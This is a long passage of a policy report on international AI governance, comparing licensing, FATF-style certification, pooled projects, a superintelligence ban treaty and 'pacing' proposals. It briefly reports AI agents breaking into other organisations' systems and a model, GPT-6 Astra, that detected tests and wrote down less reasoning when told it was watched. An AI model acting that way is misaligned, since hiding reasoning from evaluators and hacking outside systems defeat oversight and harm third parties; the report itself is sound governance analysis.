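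| Who or what needs a licence | Example threshold | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Information before training, a risk evaluation, protection against copying |
| Companies that train them | A set amount of computation | Secure systems and a record of following the rules |
| Data centres | More than 1,000 advanced chips | An account of all chips, no service to unlicensed companies, reports of frontier training |

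The example thresholds are fairly consistent with each other. A chip that does 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, as in the previous section's example, would need about 29,000 days to reach 10²⁴ operations. A data centre with 1,000 such chips could do that much training in about a month. The 10²⁴ threshold is only a hundredth of California's, and the group expected regulators to adjust it as algorithms improved.

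Member countries would ban imports of goods that incorporate AI from uncertified countries. They could also withhold chips and other supplies that AI developers in those countries need. A country might have to adopt these restrictions to be certified, so a member that left enforcement to others and kept trading with an uncertified country would risk its own certificate.

This makes the system stronger while all members stay, but more fragile if an important one leaves. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a key market left, others could follow, or the remaining members could be forced to drop the requirement.

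Small or poor countries could ask the IAIO to monitor companies on their behalf, which would be cheaper than building their own technical agencies, but their governments would still have to impose the penalties. In countries with leading developers, national regulators would do the monitoring, to limit the company secrets that reach the IAIO. Trager, Kreps and Harack write in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that the plan could start with "just a few major players" and rely on their trade rules to bring in other countries.

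### Two versions from 2026

Robert Trager, an Oxford researcher, returned to the idea on 3 December 2026, after AI agents from several companies had broken into other organisations' systems. He sees little hope that the United States and China will soon agree on a binding treaty about the pace of AI development. But he thinks governments could found a standards body within months through a declaration at a summit or a ministers' meeting. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of studies of possible models for AI governance, similarly observes that formal treaties were easier to agree on when countries founded ICAO at the end of the Second World War than they are now.

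The standards Trager suggests respond more directly to recent dangers than the 2023 licences did. Countries could have to:

- forbid the development of models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure
- make companies accept outside monitoring and safety evaluations
- allow AI to develop its own successors with little human involvement only under strict oversight, and only if people can stop it

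The body would update its standards quickly after an incident, as FATF did when it adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. It could track what companies are doing through information from developers and from the firms that rent them computing power. Those firms would watch for suspicious customers, as banks do.

Shlomit Wagman, who once chaired FATF's risk group, had made a similar proposal in May in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (Wagman, 2026). She considers finance a better model than nuclear arms control because private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure worldwide. Under her plan, governments would agree on general norms and turn them into criteria, and independent panels from the public and private sectors would then assess both companies and states.

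| | Trager and colleagues (2023) | Wagman (May 2026) | Trager (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | A group of willing states | A broad coalition such as the G20 | States at a summit or ministers' meeting |
| Who is assessed | Governments, and companies if their government asks | Governments and companies | Governments |
| Basis of the standards | Licences and the capacity to enforce them | Real-world outcomes | Public safety rules in national law |
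| Pressure to comply | Import and export limits | Market access for those who comply, rising costs for others | Import and export limits, with rewards for compliance |

Wagman prefers to judge outcomes because detailed technical rules would be out of date within months. Outcomes are easier to judge for money laundering, where assessors can count prosecutions and confiscated assets. For frontier AI, the most important outcome is that no catastrophe happens, and a year without one is little evidence of whether regulators prevented it. Assessors would need substitute measures, such as how many models a regulator tested and whether it ever stopped one. Private-sector panel members might also be lenient toward their own industry, a problem Wagman does not address.

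### From audit to blacklist

Imagine a country that rents out a data centre with 30,000 advanced chips to foreign developers and has no law on testing models. Under a procedure modelled on FATF's, its case might go like this:

1. Auditors read the country's laws and interview officials. Nobody in the government knows what the data centre's customers are training.
2. The country gets a year to fix this. It passes a testing law but hires nobody to enforce it.
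3. The body puts the country on a grey list. Trade remains legal, but some developers move their work elsewhere because they fear that they will be unable to sell models trained there.
4. After another year without progress, the country goes on the black list. Members stop selling it chips, close their best models to its users and refuse AI products developed there.
5. The government asks the international body to monitor the data centre and starts to fine violators. It passes a new audit, and trade resumes.

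The penalties in step 4 would take effect at different speeds. A developer can cut off access to its models within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026. A chip ban would leave the 30,000 existing chips running, so the data centre would fall behind only gradually.

Step 3 is the least certain. Banks avoid grey-listed countries because their own regulators can fine them heavily, while AI developers face no comparable fines for renting chips in a badly regulated country. Member governments would probably have to create such penalties before grey-listing could do a country much harm.

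### If the United States or China stays out

Trager expects both the United States and China to join, especially if their trading partners do. He would give them permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, but would not exempt them from the rules.

He would also go ahead without them. The body could still reduce the danger from other countries, and American and Chinese companies would want to keep their customers in places such as Europe and India. Members also control supplies AI companies need, including Dutch chipmaking machines and South Korean memory. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr make a similar case for a group of middle powers, including Brazil, Japan and South Africa.

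But the threat would be hard to carry out. Few governments would want to lose the best AI models, whereas members of the Montreal Protocol were giving up CFCs anyway. The United States could also retaliate by cutting its own exports. A coalition without the United States would probably do better with modest conditions that American companies can easily meet than with a ban that its own members might not enforce.

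Those conditions would have to apply to companies. If only governments could be certified, a careful American developer would be shut out if the US government refused to join, however safe its models were. The developer could lobby for better laws, but it could not earn a certificate by itself. LaForge and Orr avoid this by making market access depend on independent audits and pre-release testing. The 2023 plan would similarly let importing countries require the IAIO to monitor a company directly.

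Critics also doubt that withholding chips gives members much power. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* points out that after the United States tightened its chip controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC produced advanced chips for a Huawei phone within a year. This is good evidence that a large country with its own chip industry can partly replace the chips it loses, but much weaker evidence about the imaginary country with one data centre, which could not build a chip industry in response.

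### Good paperwork and real safety

Trager sees public standards as an advantage, because the body would not need to send inspectors to California to learn whether American law requires incident reports. But reading the law does not show whether anyone follows it. Business Standard's *Global governance gap* (2026) notes that countries apply FATF's standards with varying effectiveness, and warns that criminals could use AI to find the weakest ones. FATF's own 2022 report found that about half of countries had the necessary laws on identifying companies' real owners, but only 9% applied them effectively.

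FATF now assesses the effectiveness of a country's system separately from its laws, using 11 intended outcomes, and Trager and colleagues want the IAIO to do something similar. Such an assessment would catch the imaginary country's regulator with no staff. It might not catch a respected regulator that overlooks a specific danger, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX.

Port inspectors examine the ship as well as its certificates, which suggests a partial remedy. An importing country with enough expertise could likewise test a foreign model before allowing its sale. Such tests would still miss models that a company or government uses only internally. Robert Trager accepts that his organisation could not uncover secret state programmes without chip tracking and on-site inspections.

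### Who would write the rules

FATF's 40 members set standards for about 200 countries and territories, and a poor rating does not always put a country on the grey list. In 2016 assessors gave the United States the lowest possible rating for its rules on identifying companies' owners, but it did well enough in other areas to avoid being listed. Smaller countries could reasonably find this unfair. The problem would be worse in an AI body whose core group decided by consensus, because the United States or China could block its own listing even though the rules formally applied to it.

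Trager and colleagues would put countries with and without frontier developers on the IAIO's board, along with technical experts and civil society. They point to the IAEA, which reserves board seats for whichever countries are most advanced in nuclear technology at the time, so influence can shift as abilities spread. They accept some inequality because powerful countries might otherwise stay out.

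Secrecy would add to that inequality. Regulators may need to know about the latest algorithms to set a sensible computation threshold, but the countries that have this knowledge will not want to share it. As a compromise, a country could recommend a standard without giving the technical reasons. Poorer members would then have to accept costly rules without being able to check the reasons for them.

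### Would trade law allow it?

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules restrict discrimination between trading partners but allow exceptions for safety and security. Trager and colleagues believe their proposed limits would qualify. A WTO panel would probably weigh the importance of the goal, how much the measure contributes to it, the harm to trade and whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues are confident about the importance of preventing harm from AI, but say that how much the limits contribute to that goal and whether less restrictive alternatives exist depend on how governments design the limits.

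The United States once banned shrimp imports from countries whose fishing rules did not protect sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO ruled against the way the United States applied the ban, partly because it required other countries to adopt essentially the same rules as its own. The United States won in 2001 after agreeing to accept different rules that worked about as well. An AI body's certification would therefore be easier to defend under trade law if it accepted any system that achieved comparable safety.

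The security exception looks less useful than the 2023 report suggests. A WTO panel ruled in 2019 that governments cannot invoke it simply by declaring a security interest. The most relevant clause covers war or another emergency in international relations, and a peaceful country's lack of a testing law probably doesn't count as either.

A total import ban would also be hard to enforce. If a programmer used a model from an uncertified country to write part of an accounting program, customs officers could not reliably tell. Members of the Montreal Protocol considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. Governments could more easily block direct access to uncertified models and cloud services. Fear of retaliation would probably restrain them more than trade law, because the WTO's appeals body stopped working in 2019, so a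 country that loses a case can stall it by appealing.

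## Should frontier development be pooled in one project or forbidden?

Inspection and certification would let many companies keep building frontier models under rules. Two other designs are more drastic. One would pool all frontier development in a single project under several governments, and the other would forbid it. Both derive from a 1946 American plan for nuclear energy.

### The plan of 1946

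In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, released a plan for the international control of nuclear energy. Advisers led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, wrote it, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas. They thought inspection alone would fail because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess how each government meant to use the plant. They wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to control the world's uranium and run every plant that could produce bomb material. Countries could do safer work, such as medical research, under licence.

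Ownership by the Authority would have made cheating easier to recognise. If only the Authority may enrich uranium, an inspector who finds a national enrichment plant doesn't need to ask what it is for. The Authority would also have spread its plants among countries, so a government that seized those on its territory would not have gained a great lead.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could veto them. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, as the controls came into force.

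The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with nuclear weapons banned and existing bombs destroyed first. It expected American allies to outvote it in the new body, and without a veto it could not have blocked its own punishment. Foreign ownership of mines and plants would also have opened its closed economy to outsiders. Above all, it would have had to stop its own bomb programme while the Americans kept their knowledge and, for a time, their weapons. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, so he might have refused any version of the plan. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan got no further. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

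Hatz finds that researchers mostly treat the Baruch Plan as a warning, although some have revived the idea of international control for AI. Today, as under the Baruch Plan, the leading country would have to share its advantage, and the country behind it would have to stop before catching up.

### CERN and its namesakes

People who want to pool AI development more often mention CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954. Its members, now around 25 countries, fund it roughly in proportion to their national income. According to Chatham House, each member sends two delegates to the council, one for the government and one for science, but has a single vote. The council decides most questions by simple majority. CERN's convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public.

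CERN is a good precedent for sharing costs but a poor one for preventing others from competing. European countries shared the cost of particle accelerators through CERN because few of them could afford a large one alone, and nobody stopped the United States from building its own.

The phrase "CERN for AI" covers at least four different institutions:

| Version | What it would do | Effect on the race |
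|---|---|---|
| Public research laboratory | Give academics computing power and an alternative to company jobs | Little |
| Safety institute | Develop tests and safety methods for everyone | Little, but it reduces free-riding |
| European computing project | Build Europe's own frontier models | Adds a competitor |
| Sole builder | Develop frontier models while its members forbid anyone else to | Ends it among members |

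The AI researcher Holger Hoos hopes that a public laboratory would be a "beacon" for talent. A safety institute would have a narrower purpose but a harder problem, because it would need access to models it did not build. Chatham House points out that such an institute would depend on companies for information, and that its researchers might learn less than they would inside a leading developer. Ho and colleagues raise both concerns about their own proposal for an AI Safety Project.

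The European version has the most political support. *Building CERN for AI*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, notes that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen has called for a CERN for AI. CFG proposes spending about €35 billion over three years. Its *CERN for AI* argues that the project would make Europe less dependent on others and produce more trustworthy systems. It may do both, but a new laboratory that starts behind the leading developers gives them no reason to slow down.

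Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, prefers a merger of the leading efforts. His *My recent lecture at Berkeley* compares AI development to a world where people construct buildings alone because they don't trust one another or the law forbids them to team up. Only this fourth kind of institution would remove the pressure to race.

### An allied partnership

Besides the inspection agency and chip agreement described earlier, Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and Western AI companies. He considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, because frontier AI has military uses and each side would fear theft. He models the partnership on the F-35 fighter, which a private contractor builds for the United States and partner countries. Partners that pay more get more of the technology, and sooner.

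The partnership would start with an agreement to buy the next generation of AI chips and then a trial training run. If the run went well, members would build larger data centres and gradually bring in the remaining private and national projects, partly by reserving the best chips for the partnership, before finally making agreements with adversaries.

The US government would make the final decisions. Allies and companies could object or leave, but they would probably have no formal vote. The data centres would be in the United States, where US security agencies would protect them. Members could use the model remotely, or licensed organisations in each country could receive a copy under supervision, much as power stations receive uranium fuel from a central plant.

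Belfield ranks this partnership against private and national projects on seven qualities. He puts it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resistance to misuse, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. These are one researcher's judgements, and the first place for avoiding rivalry seems doubtful, because China may not see much difference between an American project and one that America's allies help fund.

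### An exclusive project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) goes further and proposes that members ban frontier training outside the project. Its model is Intelsat, an organisation founded in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. The United States held a majority of the shares at first, and its portion fell as other countries joined. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better model than CERN or the Manhattan Project because AGI would have mainly commercial uses.

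The United States would hold 52% of the shares. Eight other founders would hold 15% between them: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Another 10% would go to countries that agree to stop training frontier models, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Releasing a model or choosing its basic values would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need the support of at least five of the other eight.

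*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the purest version of a pooled project, with one isolated facility in a neutral country such as Singapore. Its staff would first try to build systems that match existing models and that they could prove safe, and would stop if they failed.

| | Allied partnership | Intelsat for AGI | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States, allies and companies | Nine founders; others can join, including China | Any country that signs, perhaps led by the United States and China |
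| Work outside the project | Allowed at first, then absorbed | Members ban frontier training | Illegal above a limit, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Protection of the model | American security agencies | Encrypted parts spread among founders | One site cut off from the internet |
| Benefits | Most for the United States, some for partners | Shares and cheap access for countries that stop training | Equal distribution among members |

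Shares give countries outside the project a reason to leave it alone. But a general-purpose model that can design medicines may also help design weapons, and Ho and colleagues warn that this could limit how widely a joint project shares its systems. MAGIC would begin with narrow scientific results, which it could check for danger and then give to every member at almost no cost.

### One project, one target

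A monopoly's main advantage is that it could pause without being overtaken by a rival. Forethought thinks even a few months' pause could be hugely valuable while AI is rapidly improving itself.

The project would still be racing any country that stayed outside it. Belfield hopes for a lead large enough to remove the pressure to race. Forethought would seek that lead by funding training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. It acknowledges that AGI would arrive sooner, but accepts this in exchange for more control. That makes sense only if the project then uses its lead to slow down, which its largest shareholder might not want.

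A single project would be easier to guard than half a dozen companies. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 had security likely to stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. But a thief who got into the only project would take the world's most advanced model. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that secrets can last, since the military kept its nature hidden while 130,000 people worked on it. It was hidden from the American public, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed its bomb designs to the Soviet Union. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord concluded that even with security like the Manhattan Project's, rival AI teams would stay close behind and leave little time for work on safety.

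The more serious objection to a pooled project is that it would concentrate power. Supporters reply that a few companies already hold much of this power and answer to fewer people than a group of governments would. Belfield adds that a president could hardly plan a surprise attack with the AI if allies and companies had to know about it. But they might not be able to stop the attack, because an ally that quit the partnership would leave the data centres behind.

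Forethought's plan includes two safeguards against the American government seizing the project. The model would be encrypted so that unlocking it takes two-thirds of the founders, and all the founders would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. The encryption protects a stored model, but a data centre generally has to decrypt a model to run it, and half of the computing sites would be in the United States. While the model was running, the switches would be the main protection, and an American government planning to seize the project would try to disable them first.

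### A treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed plan for a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which has studied the dangers of superintelligence for over two decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable, perhaps for decades. People could keep using existing models. The plan's forerunners include *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft that borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

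| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only listed methods |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 advanced chips | Only in monitored buildings |
| Research towards superintelligence | Forbidden |

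DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the treaty would allow.

The limit on chips supports the limit on training. The largest cluster that escapes monitoring has 16 chips, which can do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At 40% use, they would reach 10²² operations in 18 days but would need five years to reach 10²⁴. An owner therefore could not secretly train a large model on such a cluster.

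Better algorithms would soon undo this, so the treaty also restricts research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 27 in three years, and the same 16 chips could then produce the equivalent of today's forbidden model in 68 days. To enforce the research restrictions, officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and protect whistleblowers.

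A council would govern the coalition, with the United States and China as its first members, and each could veto any decision. The veto weakens inspections. A member could demand a visit to a suspicious site at a day's notice, but the council would have to approve it by consensus, so either country could block a visit to its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a visit goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it. The MIRI draft relies instead on each power's own intelligence services, which would also receive everything the inspectors learn.

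A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. If it later tried to build superintelligence, other countries could respond with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. Citing North Korea, Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice. They suggest that the United States and China might install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips.

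### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced planned legislation to ban artificial superintelligence in the United States on 3 September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, describes the ban as permanent. The legislation would also pause advanced development until a new federal agency had safety rules in place. The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and the United States would seek agreements to prevent its development elsewhere.

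Under *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, as Sanders and Casar describe it, an offender could face up to 20 years in prison and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means forced dissolution. Congress has not passed the bill, and according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), it was unclear how much support it would get.

### The case for a ban

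Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI and helped write the MAGIC proposal, argued in Persuasion in June 2026 that companies are trying to build systems that could overpower governments, and that nobody knows how to keep such systems under control. He argued that engineers train models on data without specifying the models' inner workings, so they cannot predict what a much more capable model would do. Even if one company found a way to control such systems, he argued, another could still go ahead without it.

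Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify stopping frontier development. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. They also think a ban has to come early, because once a dangerous model exists, governments must control its use as well as its training, which requires much more intrusive monitoring.

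Miotti believes that governments could enforce a ban on superintelligence because advanced chips depend on very few suppliers and large data centres are visible from space. He also points out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This is weaker support than it seems, because nuclear agreements have slowed the spread of these weapons but nine countries now have them. A ban on superintelligence would fail if even one country built it.

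### Objections and replies

Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, for the R Street Institute, complains that advocates of control rarely define the danger precisely enough for a law. The Sanders and Casar bill is open to this criticism. It defines a system as superintelligent if it matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. Most writers would call that AGI, and a prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale qualify. The MIRI treaty largely avoids the problem because anyone who exceeds its computation limit without permission breaks the rules, whatever the model can do. However, the limit also forbids many harmless models.

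Thierer also considers bans futile because countries will not give up a technology while their adversaries advance, which is the prisoner's dilemma again. Scher and colleagues reply that a superintelligence nobody can control would kill the winner of the race too, so a government that understood this would have no reason to race. This reply works only if both governments believe it and each knows that the other does. Scher and colleagues concede that neither was worried enough in mid-2025, and propose starting with smaller steps that build trust.

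Enforcement could itself lead to conflict. Thierer warns that sweeping controls could create hostility between nations, and mentions a proposal for airstrikes on data centres. The MIRI draft cites the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, the 2025 strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq as precedents for the use of force. Neither country had nuclear weapons, but the United States and China both do, so a strike by one on the other could start a far worse war. The threat of force is believable against smaller countries, but fear of restarting the race would have to be the main restraint on the United States and China.

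The lost benefits are harder to count. Thierer argues that restrictions stop people from learning by trial and error, and cites historians who blame regulation for holding back nuclear power and advanced aviation. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would allow exceptions for medicine, self-driving cars and other specialised uses, and would let everyone keep the models they have. But a more capable general model might have cured diseases that specialised ones will not. They accept this loss, along with the end of the American lead in AI.

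They also accept that tracking researchers and chips would give governments powers they could abuse, but answer that without a ban, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. Thierer would rely on soft law, professional norms and constant contact between governments, while the United States keeps up with its rivals.

### How hard is AI to make safe?

Much of this disagreement comes from different guesses about how hard the technical problem is. Thierer's approach assumes that developers can find and correct mistakes as they go, as they have with most technologies. The case for a safety institute assumes that more research can supply the missing knowledge and that companies will use it.

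Belfield and Forethought assume that the problem is harder but that a careful project with a lead of months or a few years could solve it. This is more plausible if AI can do much of the safety research, as some developers hope. Scher and colleagues doubt that it can, because a system capable of solving the problem may already be dangerous. MAGIC assumes that today's methods will not become safe but that researchers can find safe ones.

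The MIRI treaty assumes that a solution could take decades. It would end only once the field had a record of solving such problems over several years. Sanders and Casar set no such condition in their summary, so their permanent ban would stay in force even if someone found a solution, unless a later Congress repealed it.

The choice depends on how long it takes to make frontier AI safe. A pooled project could provide a year of caution, and if that is enough, a treaty banning development for decades would forgo great benefits. But if the work takes decades, a one-year lead would run out long before it was finished, and larger training runs would bring the danger closer.

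## Can any institution keep pace with AI capability?

All the institutions described so far need time to act, and AI models improve in the meantime. METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack, reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate held, the length would grow about tenfold in a year.

| Procedure | Time | Growth in task length | A model that could do an eight-hour task could then do |
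|---|---|---|---|
| Review before release | 30 days | 1.2 times | A 10-hour task |
| Wait before a Montreal Protocol adjustment binds members | 6 months | 3 times | A 25-hour task |
| US pause on gain-of-function funding, 2014–2017 | 38 months | 1,500 times | A 12,000-hour task, or six years of full-time work |

The second row leaves out the six months' notice that a proposal needs. Including that notice, a new control takes at least a year, and task length would grow about tenfold in that time. A 30-day review would finish while the model was still near the frontier, but officials who spent 38 months writing rules would be applying them to very different systems from those that existed when they began.

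### What task length leaves out

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with an eight-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take people eight hours. That is too unreliable for accounting but can be enough for hacking, where someone who can try a hundred times needs only one success.

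A horizon 1,500 times as long does not make a model 1,500 times as dangerous. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmarks can usually rank models but can't show how many times better one is than another, so a small rise in a score could mean a huge gain in ability or almost none. METR's tasks also mostly involve software. In the 2025 summary of its paper, METR acknowledged that it was unclear how the measure corresponds to real-world impact, and that the models of the time could not reliably do the work of a remote assistant.

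The last row of the table is also a long extrapolation. In 2025 METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months, which would give growth of only about 43 times in 38 months. The trend could slow again, or speed up further if AI does more of the research. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and found the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR ruled out growth in computing power as the cause and guessed that most of the speed-up came from AI's help. It warned that the finding might hold only for well-specified tasks that a computer can grade.

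### Thresholds, and who declares them crossed

Capability thresholds save time because officials decide the consequences in advance. American banking law has worked this way since 1991. When a bank's capital falls below fixed levels, its regulator must restrict its activities, and at the lowest level must normally take the bank over within 90 days. Many banks still failed at great expense after 2008, because their reported capital fell only after their loans had gone bad.

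Amodei has suggested a similar system of checkpoints for AI. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, a developer whose model reached a defined ability would need evidence of specific safety properties before advancing or deploying it.

Somebody has to decide whether a model has reached the threshold, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows why it matters who does. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that the model detected that it was in a test around half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

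A rule requiring proof of safety would have stopped this release if someone other than OpenAI had applied it, but a rule that applied only after testers had proved a danger would not have. Another weakness of OpenAI's framework is that since 2025 it has let the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

An outside evaluator would have less reason than the company to overlook that a model had crossed a capability threshold, but may lack the authority to stop the company. A government has that authority but may act for political reasons. As a compromise, an evaluator's finding could take effect at once, and a regulator could have a few days to overturn it. This would be fast, but it would make the choice of evaluator even more important.

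### Five other ways to speed up rules

**Delegated power.** A legislature can set the aim of a law and let an agency change the technical details. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can change the computation threshold unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, a period they can double. An agency with this power can also loosen a rule under pressure from industry. In the United States, Congress would have to spell out what the agency may change, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

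Testers could revise their AI tests every quarter. The World Health Organization does something similar for flu vaccines, with experts choosing new strains twice a year. Manufacturers then need about six months to make the vaccine. In 2014 one virus changed after the experts had chosen, and the vaccine protected people poorly that winter. AI tests take less time to make, but they also become useless faster, because developers can train models on the questions. Revising the tests so often also makes it hard to compare a model tested in March with one tested in June, unless the testers keep some questions secret and reuse them.

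**Sunset clauses.** A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This prevents outdated rules from surviving through neglect, but useful rules can also lapse if the legislature fails to act. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave legal protection, including against antitrust claims, to companies that shared information about cyberattacks. It lapsed on 30 September 2025 amid a budget dispute, and Congress did not revive it until November.

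Standing emergency powers let an official act quickly because the law has already granted them. WHO's director-general, for example, can declare an international health emergency after consulting a committee of experts. The committee could not agree about COVID-19 when it met on 22 and 23 January 2020, and the declaration came on 30 January. A week's delay would be too long if someone could copy a dangerous AI model in hours. WHO's declaration also doesn't oblige countries to do anything. A power strong enough to stop an AI model would be easier to abuse.

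Governments can set rules before a capability arrives, as the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 did by banning nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had put one there. Governments had little to give up, which made agreement easier. But the Soviet Union later deployed a missile designed to enter orbit and come down before completing a full circuit, and the United States did not treat this as a violation. Early AI rules could have similar gaps. Lawfare warns that the definitions in many state and federal bills may not cover future models.

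### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Institutions would have an easier job if AI developed more slowly. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei asked companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. He wrote that under this "pacing," companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so, but training would not have to halt.

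Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little from the weak models available then about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can now study deception and cheating in real systems. Amodei believes they could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities.

Anthropic committed only to the first of the plan's three steps, letting evaluators work inside the company. They would get desks, badges and company laptops, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Anthropic could remove sensitive information from their reports but not findings it disliked. Infobae points out that this step lets others check what Anthropic does, but it doesn't slow anything down.

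The second step is common limits among companies in democracies, and the third is an agreement with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four possible levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Amodei compares this limit to the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet missiles.

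A serious problem with the comparison to arms control is that satellites could count missile silos, but even inspectors who count chips can't tell how much of the computing is training. Arms negotiators have often limited only what they could detect. The 1963 test ban, for example, covered nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water but left out underground ones, which were harder to detect.

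Measuring progress is hard even inside a company. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, OpenAI has proposed measuring perplexity, or how well a model predicts unseen text, after the first and largest stage of training. Companies can calculate perplexity easily, but they would have to agree on the same text, and the measure would miss abilities that models gain from later training.

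### How the other companies responded

Sam Altman agreed with Amodei the day the essay appeared and promised to give evaluators the same kind of access at OpenAI. The next day he added that companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. OpenAI had already paused training on GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold. Like Amodei, Altman said pacing did not mean stopping.

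Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slower pace. His July plan for an industry-funded testing body already provided for a coordinated slowdown. That body would run the slowdown, whereas Amodei's second step has no institution to do so. But as long as membership is voluntary, a company that doesn't want to slow down can leave.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone. Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January at the earliest. The postponement let it move staff to security work, where they found and fixed over 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

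In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that it would take six more generations of models to get from the start of self-improvement to a decisive level of ability. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add between a year and a year and a half, which is closer to the time Amodei hoped to gain. These figures are upper limits, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

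The evaluators also have narrower access than Amodei promised. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in but writes that neither gives them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets.

### The antitrust problem

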